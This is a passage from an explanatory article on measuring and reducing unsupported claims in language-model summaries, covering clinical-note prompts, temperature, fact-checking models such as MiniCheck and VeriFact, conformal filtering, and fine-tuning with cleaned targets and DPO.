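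The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They graded 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Invented details were the most common type of unsupported sentence, and negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%. Major unsupported sentences appeared most often in the plan for the patient's care, whereas 55% of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problems.

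The researchers then assessed the risk from major errors with a method borrowed from medical device regulation. It combines an error's frequency, on a five-step scale from below 1% to above 90%, with its potential harm, from brief inconvenience for one patient to the death of several. A rare error can therefore carry a high risk.

The 1.47% average mixes good configurations with bad ones, so it does not describe any one system. One configuration produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. The table shows how the error counts changed in three of the comparisons, each based on 25 notes per version.

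| Change | Unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template, detailed style rules and an "unknown" option | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Style rules and fixed headings, for notes in a structured data format | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | Major: 4 to 25; minor: 5 to 29 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |

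The better prompt had concrete style rules, which told the model to preserve quantities, list each medicine with its dose and frequency, and record important negative findings such as the absence of fever. The earlier prompt relied more on urging the model to be careful, with lines such as "Every decision you take is life or death". The better prompt dropped that line but kept a general demand for accuracy. This fits the suspicion that appeals for accuracy do little, but it does not prove it. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but between these two versions they changed the template, the style rules and the opening lines together, so we can't tell which change mattered.

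Extracting facts first made everything worse. This resembles the quotation technique, except that the model broke the transcript into concise facts and wrote the note from those. Anything lost or distorted in the first step could carry over into the note. Verbatim quotations might avoid some of that damage, though they too can lose their context. A new template-driven method also produced more major unsupported sentences and more minor omissions than the best free-text prompt.

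Two configurations added a second pass, one of them on notes that already contained errors, but the article does not discuss how well the second pass worked. In another configuration, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more unsupported sentences than the model's but fewer omissions. The article's larger claim, that its best prompts outperform human note-takers, relies on error rates from a different study.

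### The cost of knowing whether a prompt works

Asgari and colleagues report the fall in major unsupported sentences from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction, but this is weak evidence that the prompts differ. If both prompts were equally prone to error and the errors were independent, five errors would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, since chance alone would produce a split like that about 2% of the time. Extracting facts made the results worse by far more than chance could plausibly explain.

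More labels would settle the question. If the same rates held over 100 notes per prompt, the counts would be 16 and 4, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Two doctors checked each note and received £5 each, so labelling 25 notes cost about £250 and labelling 100 would cost about £1,000. This estimate is low because it leaves out the senior clinicians' time, and few doctors would normally read an average note and its transcript, about 140 sentences in total, for £5.

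If a team keeps revising a prompt until it does well on transcripts of the same 25 consultations, the prompt may work better on those consultations than on others. A fair final test needs new transcripts, which also have to be labelled.

Automatic scores are cheaper, but they can make a trivial change look important. Williams used an automatic checker to score 1,800 summaries written with research abstracts in the prompt as background and 1,800 written without them. With the abstracts, the average probability that the trial record supported a sentence was 1.25 percentage points higher. Because there were so many summaries, the difference was highly statistically significant, but a reader would probably not notice it.

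Validating a prompt therefore takes more work than writing it, and the developer must repeat that work whenever the model changes. Skipping validation is risky because a bad instruction can look just like a good one. A developer who told DeepSeek to avoid inaccuracies would have had no reason to expect broader summaries, and would have discovered them only by comparing the summaries with their sources.

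### Temperature and word probabilities

Developers can also change how the model picks its words without changing the prompt. At each step, the model gives every possible next word (strictly, each token) a score. Software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, while lowering it makes the highest-scoring word more likely. At temperature 0, the model always picks that word.

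Suppose the source says that a drug "reduced" pain, and the model gives "reduces" a score of 3 and "reduced" a score of 2. If these are the only candidates, the broader word "reduces" has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 81% at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0 the model always writes "reduces", or always "reduced" if the scores are swapped. Temperature 0 therefore stops the model from occasionally choosing a lower-scoring word, which helps only if the highest-scoring word is faithful.

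Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A model that generalised in 50% of its summaries at 0.7 would therefore do so in about 19% at 0. This effect was larger than the average effect of any of their prompts. However, both Williams and Asgari and colleagues still found unsupported claims at temperature 0. Many chat applications also do not let users change the temperature.

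*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further and changes the scores themselves. The simplest version adds a fixed amount to the score of every word that appears in the source. In the example, adding 2 to the score of "reduced" would raise it from 2 to 4, ahead of "reduces" at 3, and give "reduced" a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1.

A second version gives a larger boost when the document changes the model's predictions more. The software compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the document, and measures the difference *D* on a scale from 0 to 1. The boost is δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × *D*, where the developer chooses the lowest and highest values. The third version also gives more of the boost to words that seem most relevant, based on the model's attention to them and how close their meaning is to the rest of the source.

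Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the second version with Llama 3 8B scored 66.9 on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, while the best rival method scored 51.9. On longer news summaries, the gains were at most a few points. The rival methods also intervene during generation, and the main results leave out the same models without any intervention, so they do not show how much the method improves on ordinary output.

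The method did badly when the source contradicted the model's stored knowledge. On such questions, its best version answered 34.9% correctly with Llama 3 8B. AdaCAD, a rival method that amplifies the document's effect on the model's predictions, reached 86.5%.

Boosting the source's words also has a more basic limit, because a fixed boost raises a wrong word as much as a right one if both are in the source. In one of the researchers' examples, the source gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 21,196 kilometres and mentions an earlier estimate of 8,850. The method produced the right answer, but a fixed boost doesn't favour it over the earlier estimate. A model can also write a false sentence using only words from the source.

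The method also requires the model's score for every candidate word at every step, and the third version requires its attention values too. Organisations that run an open-weight model on their own computers can obtain these, but customers who use a model through a company's interface generally cannot. Those customers can adjust only the prompt and, in some cases, the temperature.

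## Checking an answer after it is written: the MiniCheck model

Checking needs only the finished answer and its source, so even customers without access to a model's internal scores can do it. A typical system splits the answer into claims, finds the source passages relevant to each claim, scores how well they support it, and acts on the claims that fail.

### One hospital summary, claim by claim

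*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks text about a patient against the patient's hospital record. In one example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. According to one sentence of the summary, he needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure because his septic shock was worsening.

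VeriFact first uses the same Llama model to split the summary's six sentences into 30 claims. The sentence about septic shock becomes one claim about the drugs and another about the tube, so the system can pass one and fail the other. Splitting can also introduce errors. Another summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the model extracted the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis". But an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs, since nobody can check "it was normal" without knowing what "it" was.

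Next, the system searches the record, which it has already broken into short facts in the same way. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the closest-matching facts. For the breathing tube, these included nursing notes recording that staff had inserted it for a procedure and removed it shortly after he returned to intensive care. The search can miss the relevant passage. VeriFact reported no mention of the vomiting described in the summary, but it had checked only the facts it retrieved. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting. In one configuration, agreement with clinicians rose from 70.9% with five facts to 77.3% with ten and 88.8% with 50.

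Llama then reads each claim alongside the retrieved facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed. It passed 27 of the 30 claims. The claim about the tube failed because the notes gave a different reason for it.

A verdict can change when the same evidence is presented in a different order. One claim in the study was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The system retrieved seven facts, including two that attributed the confusion to infection. The verdict was Not Supported when the facts were in order of relevance, but Supported when they were in order of date. The order made little difference to average accuracy, so an average would not reveal how unstable individual verdicts were.

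The final step is to decide what to do with a claim that fails the check. Deleting the one about the breathing tube would remove the wrong reason, but the summary would then report the removal of a tube it had never mentioned. Rewriting the claim to say that staff inserted the tube for a procedure would be better, but the rewritten text is new model output and also needs checking. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that keep only the confirmed parts of an answer and others that look for more evidence before revising it. *GenAudit* presents a tool that leaves the decision to a person, who sees suggested edits and the evidence for claims that seem to have support.

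A system can also withhold doubtful sentences until a clinician has reviewed them. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, did this without a separate checker. They measured how strongly the model's attention focused on particular source sentences as it wrote, and treated diffuse attention as a warning sign. With a model fine-tuned on medical data, withholding the least-grounded 20% of the output raised the faithful share from 61.7% to 72.6%, so more than a quarter of the remaining text was still unfaithful. The signal was much weaker in a general-purpose model.

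### How MiniCheck learned to check

Checking every claim with a large model takes a lot of computation, because one answer can contain dozens of claims. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a much smaller checker, MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters. It reads a passage and a sentence and produces a score from 0 to 1. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. If there are several passages, the highest score is used.

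Training a checker requires many examples of claims that a passage almost supports, and people had labelled too few real ones. Tang and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's models to generate synthetic ones in two ways.

One method starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds a document around it. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, if the fact is that patients woke less often on a new inhaler than on a placebo, the sentences might be "The inhaler group woke twice a week on average" and "The placebo group woke four times a week". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example. To make an unsupported example, it writes the document again without one of the sentences. The new document is still about the right trial and contains half of the evidence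 for the fact, so a checker that looks only for shared words or a shared topic will wrongly mark the claim as supported. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining material doesn't support the fact in another way.

The other method starts from a real document, so that the training text is more like the text the checker will be used on. The researchers cut the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They then delete the sentences of a part one at a time and test automatically whether the rest still supports each fact in the summary. They also pair each summary with the other two parts of the document, which may contain only some of the summary's facts.

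Both methods produce sets of near-identical examples with different labels, which force the model to attend to the detail that separates them. The two methods together yielded about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an older collection of sentence pairs, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong.

The MiniCheck paper tested the model on about 13,000 human-labeled claims from ten datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that passes everything scores 50%.

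| Checker | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore (earlier small checker) | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |

MiniCheck therefore matched the best large models of early 2024 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But none of these models was very accurate, and the averages hide large differences between collections. MiniCheck scored 86.2% on one and 59.0% on another, where GPT-4 scored 59.2%. The synthetic documents used for training averaged under 200 words, so the model had little practice with long sources.

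Tang and colleagues also tested whether splitting sentences into smaller claims helps. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and it required two to four times as many checks. Rewriting sentences so that they made sense alone did not help either, perhaps because the passages already made the context clear. Splitting still helps locate the part of a long sentence that failed the check. Clinicians in the VeriFact study also agreed more often about single claims (88.5%) than about whole sentences (84.7%).

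### Checkers in 2026

Newer checkers often mark the exact words that lack support, which makes correction easier. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven methods on 6,461 human-annotated texts covering six tasks. The table gives F1 scores for whole sentences, because MiniCheck doesn't mark individual words. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors that the checker catches, and runs from 0 to 1. The MiniCheck model tested here is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

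| Checker | Answers from a supplied text | Text from structured data | Summaries | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.691 |
| Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.590 | 0.638 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.466 | 0.492 | 0.737 | 0.632 |

RAGTruth is a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. The test cases in the first two columns come from it, so the checker fine-tuned on RAGTruth had already trained on similar cases. That checker scored 0.845 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.349 on FaithBench's. MiniCheck scored 0.378 on FaithBench, and GPT-5 mini had the highest score there, at only 0.493. A small trained checker can therefore be the best choice for material like its training data but a poor choice for other material, while a prompted reasoning model performs more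 consistently.

One reason is that trained checkers learn how common errors were in their training data. Another small checker, PsiloQA, was trained on a set in which 96% of the answers contained an error. It learned to flag nearly everything, so it scored 0.906 on a collection of summaries in which 91% had errors, but 0.094 on RAGTruth's questions, where errors are rare.

Reasoning also reduced false alarms. The small model Qwen3-4B marked so many faithful passages that it averaged 0.13 on texts with no errors, but reasoning first raised its average to 0.67. GPT-5 mini, with reasoning, at least partly found 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the misses, and it attributed 64% to mistakes in the human labels. Of the misses it considered genuine, about two in five were overgeneralisations, the largest group and the same kind of error that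 Peters and Chin-Yee counted in science summaries. No expert verified these classifications, so the proportions are rough.

Checking is also possible without special hardware. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran small public models on a laptop. They measured how often a checker rates a randomly chosen unfaithful text as more likely to be unfaithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their best method scored 0.873 on answers to questions, 0.749 on dialogue and 0.574 on summaries.

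The poor result for summaries came largely from the set-up. The main checker read only the first 800 characters of each article, while the median article had 3,458. Doubling the limit raised its score from 0.567 to 0.629, but doubling it again lowered it to 0.577, because the text was now longer than the model was configured to handle. Comparing every sentence of the summary with every section of the article worked better, at 0.683, but took about twenty times as many model calls. On the laptop, checking 2,000 summaries this way would take about three hours instead of nine minutes.

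The 0.873 for question answering probably overstates how well the method would do on real errors. ChatGPT had deliberately written the unfaithful answers to look plausible, and they resembled the source more closely than the faithful ones did. The best method therefore treated similarity to the source as a sign of error. Without that clue, the model that tests for support scored 0.795.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 data sets, though it mostly concerns whether answers are true rather than faithful to a source. Its ranking of detectors also depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. A published score is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will work on a hospital's notes or a law firm's contracts, so the developer has to test it on labelled examples of those documents.

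### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model writes 1,000 claims and 30 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It flags 24 of the 30 bad claims and 97 of the 970 good ones, 121 in all, and misses 6. Only one flag in five is right. What the developer does next determines what readers see:

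| Action | Claims shown | Unsupported claims shown | Good claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Delete all 121 flagged claims | 879 | 6 (0.7%) | 97 |
| Have a person review the 121 and delete only the bad ones | 976 | 6 (0.6%) | 0 |

Deletion brings the error rate below 1%, but it removes four good claims for every bad one. If the 1,000 claims come from 50 discharge summaries, each summary loses about two true statements, one of which might record an allergy.

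Human review avoids that loss if the reviewer makes no mistakes, but it takes time. In the VeriFact study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so each judgement took about two and a half minutes. At that speed, reviewing only the 121 flagged claims would take about five hours but miss the 6 errors the checker didn't flag, while reviewing all 1,000 claims would take about 40 hours.

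In general, if a share *p* of claims is unsupported, and the checker flags a share *s* of the unsupported claims and a share *f* of the supported ones, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same checker's flags would be correct two times in three if 20% of claims were unsupported, but only about one time in nine at the 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found in sentences of clinical notes. Flags therefore become less reliable as the writing model improves, even if the checker stays the same, and reviewers who see many false alarms may stop reading the flags carefully.

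The hypothetical checker has a balanced accuracy of 85%, well above the averages in the MiniCheck study. A checker that classified 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported claims correctly would catch 22 or 23 unsupported claims but wrongly flag about 243 supported ones.

### Conformal filtering: a cut-off with a guarantee

A stricter cut-off catches more errors and deletes more good claims, so someone has to decide where to set it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a statistical method, conformal prediction, to choose the cut-off from labelled examples. The procedure has five steps:

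1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will face, generate an answer to each and split the answers into claims.
2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be right, and have people label each claim right or wrong.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its wrong claims. If those claims score 0.3 and 0.7, the cut-off must be just above 0.7, even though this also removes a correct claim that scores 0.6.
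4. Sort the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of answers that may still contain an error.
5. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below that cut-off.

With 50 labelled answers and an *α* of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the developer uses the 46th cut-off. A new answer's lowest safe cut-off is unknown, but if the question comes from the same pool as the labelled ones, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the sorted list. In 46 of those places, the chosen cut-off is high enough. The probability that the filtered answer contains no wrong claim is therefore at least 46/51, or about 90.2%.

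This guarantee covers whole answers, which makes it stronger than a 90% rate per claim. It holds even when the scores are inaccurate, because poor scores only lead to a higher cut-off, which deletes more claims. But an empty answer counts as free of errors, so a system can meet the guarantee without giving useful answers.

The number of labelled answers also limits how strict the guarantee can be, since *α* cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). Fifty answers support a guarantee of at most about 98%, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 answers. Near the limit, the result depends on very few examples. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 30 labelled questions and targets of up to 95%. At 95%, the rule selects the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single bad answer determines how much the system deletes from all the other answers.

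Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without source documents, so they measured factuality, but the same procedure works with labels for support. They labelled 50 answers from each of three data sets. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to 80% and removed about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised that share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. Over many random divisions of the data, the average result was very close to the target. However, results varied between individual sets of labelled answers with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a team that labels one small set and aims for 90% could easily get closer to 80%.

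The guarantee also depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, this time with a source document for each question. They set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to the output of other models. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. If the writing model changes, the guarantee may therefore not hold until people label a new set of answers.

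In another test, they replaced some of the correct claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding a similar proportion of false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left far more answers empty. The scores could not separate the plausible false claims from true ones, so the only safe cut-off deleted nearly everything. To use this fix, a developer would also have to know in advance how common such claims will be.

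Chen and colleagues found that a small model with 184 million parameters, trained to test whether a text supports a statement, matched or beat the larger language models they prompted for scores. They say it used more than 100 times less computation. Their own estimates for a single pass imply a saving of about 29 times against gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger models. In some tests they asked that model for five scores per claim and averaged them, which would raise the saving to nearly 150 times.

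### VeriFact against clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. For each patient they used the doctor's original summary and one written by Llama. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement. The reference label was decided by majority vote, with further review of unresolved cases.

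On Llama's summaries, VeriFact's best settings agreed with the reference labels on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may be better at this task than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. Reference labels that pool several opinions vary less than one clinician's labels, so they are easier to agree with. VeriFact's figures also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, chosen using the same statements it was scored on. A fairer test would compare each clinician with the consensus of the others and score VeriFact on new cases.

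The clinicians disagreed most about the claims a checker is meant to catch. Among the single claims in Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, agreement was 34.0%. Selecting claims this way necessarily lowers the figure, but clinicians who recognised the same errors would still have agreed far more often. Sending flagged claims to one doctor is therefore a less reliable safeguard than the table of actions implies.

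VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries. Even when Chung and colleagues merged Not Supported and Not Addressed into one label, VeriFact agreed with the reference on only 79.2% of claims. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that were missing from the collection, so many of their statements had no support in the record. Similarly, if a doctor added something the patient said that morning to a model's draft, the checker could flag it, even though it may be the most current information in the summary.

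Errors in the record cause the opposite problem. Doctors may correct a mistaken diagnosis in a later note, but the earlier note stays in the file, and VeriFact can retrieve it and pass a claim that repeats the mistake. Like any method that checks only the claims in an output, VeriFact also cannot detect omissions.

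## Fine-tuning: summaries of hospital stays

A checker leaves the model that writes the summaries unchanged, so the model keeps making the same mistakes and the developer keeps paying to catch them. With fine-tuning, the developer pays once for training that changes the model's weights, and each later summary costs about as much as it did before.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair a source with a target, the output the model should imitate. Given the source and the target's opening words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the weights to make the target's actual next word more likely. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the sum of −log *p* over the target's words, where *p* is the probability the model gave each word. (All logarithms in this section are natural.) A word given a probability of 50% adds 0.7 to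 the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

The formula does not depend on whether the source supports a word. Suppose a doctor's summary tells a patient to keep an arm in a sling for six weeks, but the record given to the model mentions no duration. The model cannot infer the number, so it gives "six" a low probability, which adds a lot to the loss. Training then makes the model more likely to write a number of weeks in similar sentences, whether or not the record contains one. Unsupported words are often the hardest to predict, so they can have a large effect on what the model learns.

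### Unsupported claims in doctors' summaries

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, measured how common such targets are, using anonymised notes from a Boston hospital. The source in each example was the Brief Hospital Course, a section doctors write for other medical staff. The target was the Discharge Instructions, which explain the stay to the patient.

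Two sixth-year medical students read 100 of these pairs. They marked everything in the doctors' summaries that the source did not support, but allowed general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed". They found 286 errors, of which 271 were unsupported claims and 15 contradicted the source.

Most of these are errors only when judged against the source the model is given. Like the doctors in the VeriFact study, these doctors could draw on information that the source did not contain.

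Marking the 100 summaries took each student 30 hours, and settling disagreements took another 6. Both students had independently marked only 54% of the errors on the final list. Working alone, one would have missed 29% of the errors and the other 16%, so a single labeller would have left many unsupported claims in the training data.

### Training on cleaned examples

Hegselmann and colleagues then made a cleaned copy of the 100 summaries by hand, replacing each marked passage with a useful fact from the source or deleting it. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none in its prompt. Each of the five set-ups summarised the same 20 new records, and the students marked the results without being told which model had written them.

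| Model and examples | Errors in 20 summaries | Mean per summary (standard deviation) | Key facts missing per summary | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 original | 52 | 2.60 (2.39) | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 cleaned | 31 | 1.55 (1.99) | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original in the prompt | 14 | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned in the prompt | 8 | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.97 | 159 |
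| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the examples cut Llama's errors by 40% without making its summaries much shorter or less complete. Most of the improvement came from having fewer unsupported medical conditions, which fell from 16 to 7, and fewer unsupported details about medicines, which fell from 9 to 1. In an illustration with an invented record, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for a diabetic patient to take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, although the record mentioned a suggestion to increase the drug without giving a dose. The model trained on cleaned summaries left the dose out. Both models generated an incorrect instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

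The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks from the averages alone, because the number of errors varied widely between summaries. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 fewer errors per summary with cleaned examples to 0.4 more. Both models summarised the same records, so comparing them record by record might narrow that range. An improvement is plausible, since removing unsupported claims from the targets should reduce them in the output, but 20 records are too few to estimate its size.

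For GPT-4, the difference between original and cleaned examples is even less certain. If both prompts were equally error-prone and the errors were independent, 22 errors would split at least as unevenly as 14 and 8 about 29% of the time. GPT-4 also did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones. It made fewer errors than either version of Llama and left out fewer key facts, although its summaries were over 50% longer. A hospital choosing between these set-ups would have gained more by switching from Llama to GPT-4 than by paying for the cleaned data.

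Cleaning mostly took human time. The students spent a combined 72 hours labelling the training examples, while one training run for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 8 hours on two graphics processors. Labelling the 100 model-written summaries took another 48 hours. The article gives a total of 70 hours per student, but its separate figures add up to 60. Still, 100 examples is a small number, and Hegselmann and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier project that automatically revised 45,000 training examples.

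If the developers had chosen a model by ROUGE, a common automatic score, they would have picked a less faithful one. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference summary, here the doctor's own. When the reference contains unsupported claims, a model can raise its score by imitating them. LED, an older model trained on tens of thousands of the doctors' summaries, had the highest ROUGE scores. But when the students rated consistency with the source from 1 to 5, LED had a median of 3, the same as the doctors' summaries, while a version of Llama trained on 100 cleaned and polished examples had a median of 4.

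### Targets that go beyond what the model knows

Fine-tuning can also make a model less reliable when there is no source document. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall like this when the training data contained no new facts.

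Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts do damage mainly by interfering with stored facts about similar things. In their tests with invented facts, those about things with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, but even a million facts about things named with random strings of characters did almost none. If the damage came from rewarding an answer to every question, which would teach the model to answer whether it knows or not, both kinds of fact should have done similar damage. Penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2.

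These experiments measured factuality, and the hospital errors may have a different cause. "Six weeks in a sling" is hardly new information to a language model, but it is unsupported if the record gives no duration. A habit of adding such details is therefore still a reasonable explanation, though neither hospital study in this section tests it directly.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) rewrote training targets to keep only claims that the original model could recall consistently, and the fine-tuned models made fewer factual errors. Hegselmann's cleaned summaries apply the same principle to a source document, by removing from the target any information the model has no way to get.

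Training on accurate targets may also teach a model to pay less attention to the user's text if the model can produce many of those targets from memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that this is often possible even when the example includes a document. The paper proposes adding a marker to the examples that do depend on the document, so that the same marker can later be used to prompt the model to draw on the document it is given.

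### Several methods on one hospital task

Cleaning targets by hand is slow, so Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tried to automate the correction. They used the same kind of hospital records and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model than Llama 2 70B. Their method has four steps:

1. The model summarises a record.
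2. An automatic detector marks passages that may be unsupported.
3. The model rewrites the summary. Its instructions are to correct or remove marked passages that the record does not support, keep those that are accurate, and add important information that is missing.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.

The researchers tried two detectors. MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms, can flag a term in the summary that does not appear in the record. The other, which they call MedAlign, is a language model prompted with guidelines for marking errors.

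A hospital can use this cycle on every summary, but this takes several extra model calls each time. It can also use the first draft and the final revision as a preference pair for training, with the revision marked as better, so no person has to label the pair. Seethakantha and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) so that it would write a better summary at the first attempt.

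Clinicians then counted the errors without knowing which method had produced each summary. They also rated relevance from 1 to 5, where a higher score means fewer key points are missing.

| Method, all with Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported claims | Contradicted claims | All errors | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
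| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| DPO on revisions made with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries almost doubled the number of errors. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported details about medicines from 1 to 8. A manager who judged the fine-tuned model by its prose would probably still have approved it, because the summaries read better. Average ratings rose from 4.05 to 4.53 for fluency and from 3.83 to 4.43 for coherence.

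### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one preference pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊) ) − log( π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋) ) ] )

- *y*₊ is the preferred output and *y*₋ the rejected one. Both respond to the same prompt and source.
- π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole output *y*, which is the product of its probabilities for each word in turn.
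- π₀(*y*) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the same output. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before DPO, and its weights do not change.
- *β* is a positive number that controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. A higher value keeps it closer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

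Each ratio shows how much more or less likely an output has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred output's ratio rises relative to the rejected output's.

For example, a patient's record might describe pneumonia but not mention a leg ultrasound. The model's draft is "You were admitted with pneumonia. Your leg ultrasound was negative." The revision is "You were admitted with pneumonia." The probabilities below are invented and far higher than they would be for a summary of realistic length.

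| | Before training | After some training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Draft (rejected) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.69, even though the model is four times as likely to write the draft as the revision. After some training, the difference between the logarithms is log 2 − log 0.25 = 2.08. With *β* at 0.5, the value inside σ is 1.04, σ gives 0.74 and the loss is 0.30.

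Each update makes the revision more likely and the draft less likely. Its size depends on 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.26, so the updates for this pair get smaller as the model learns it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

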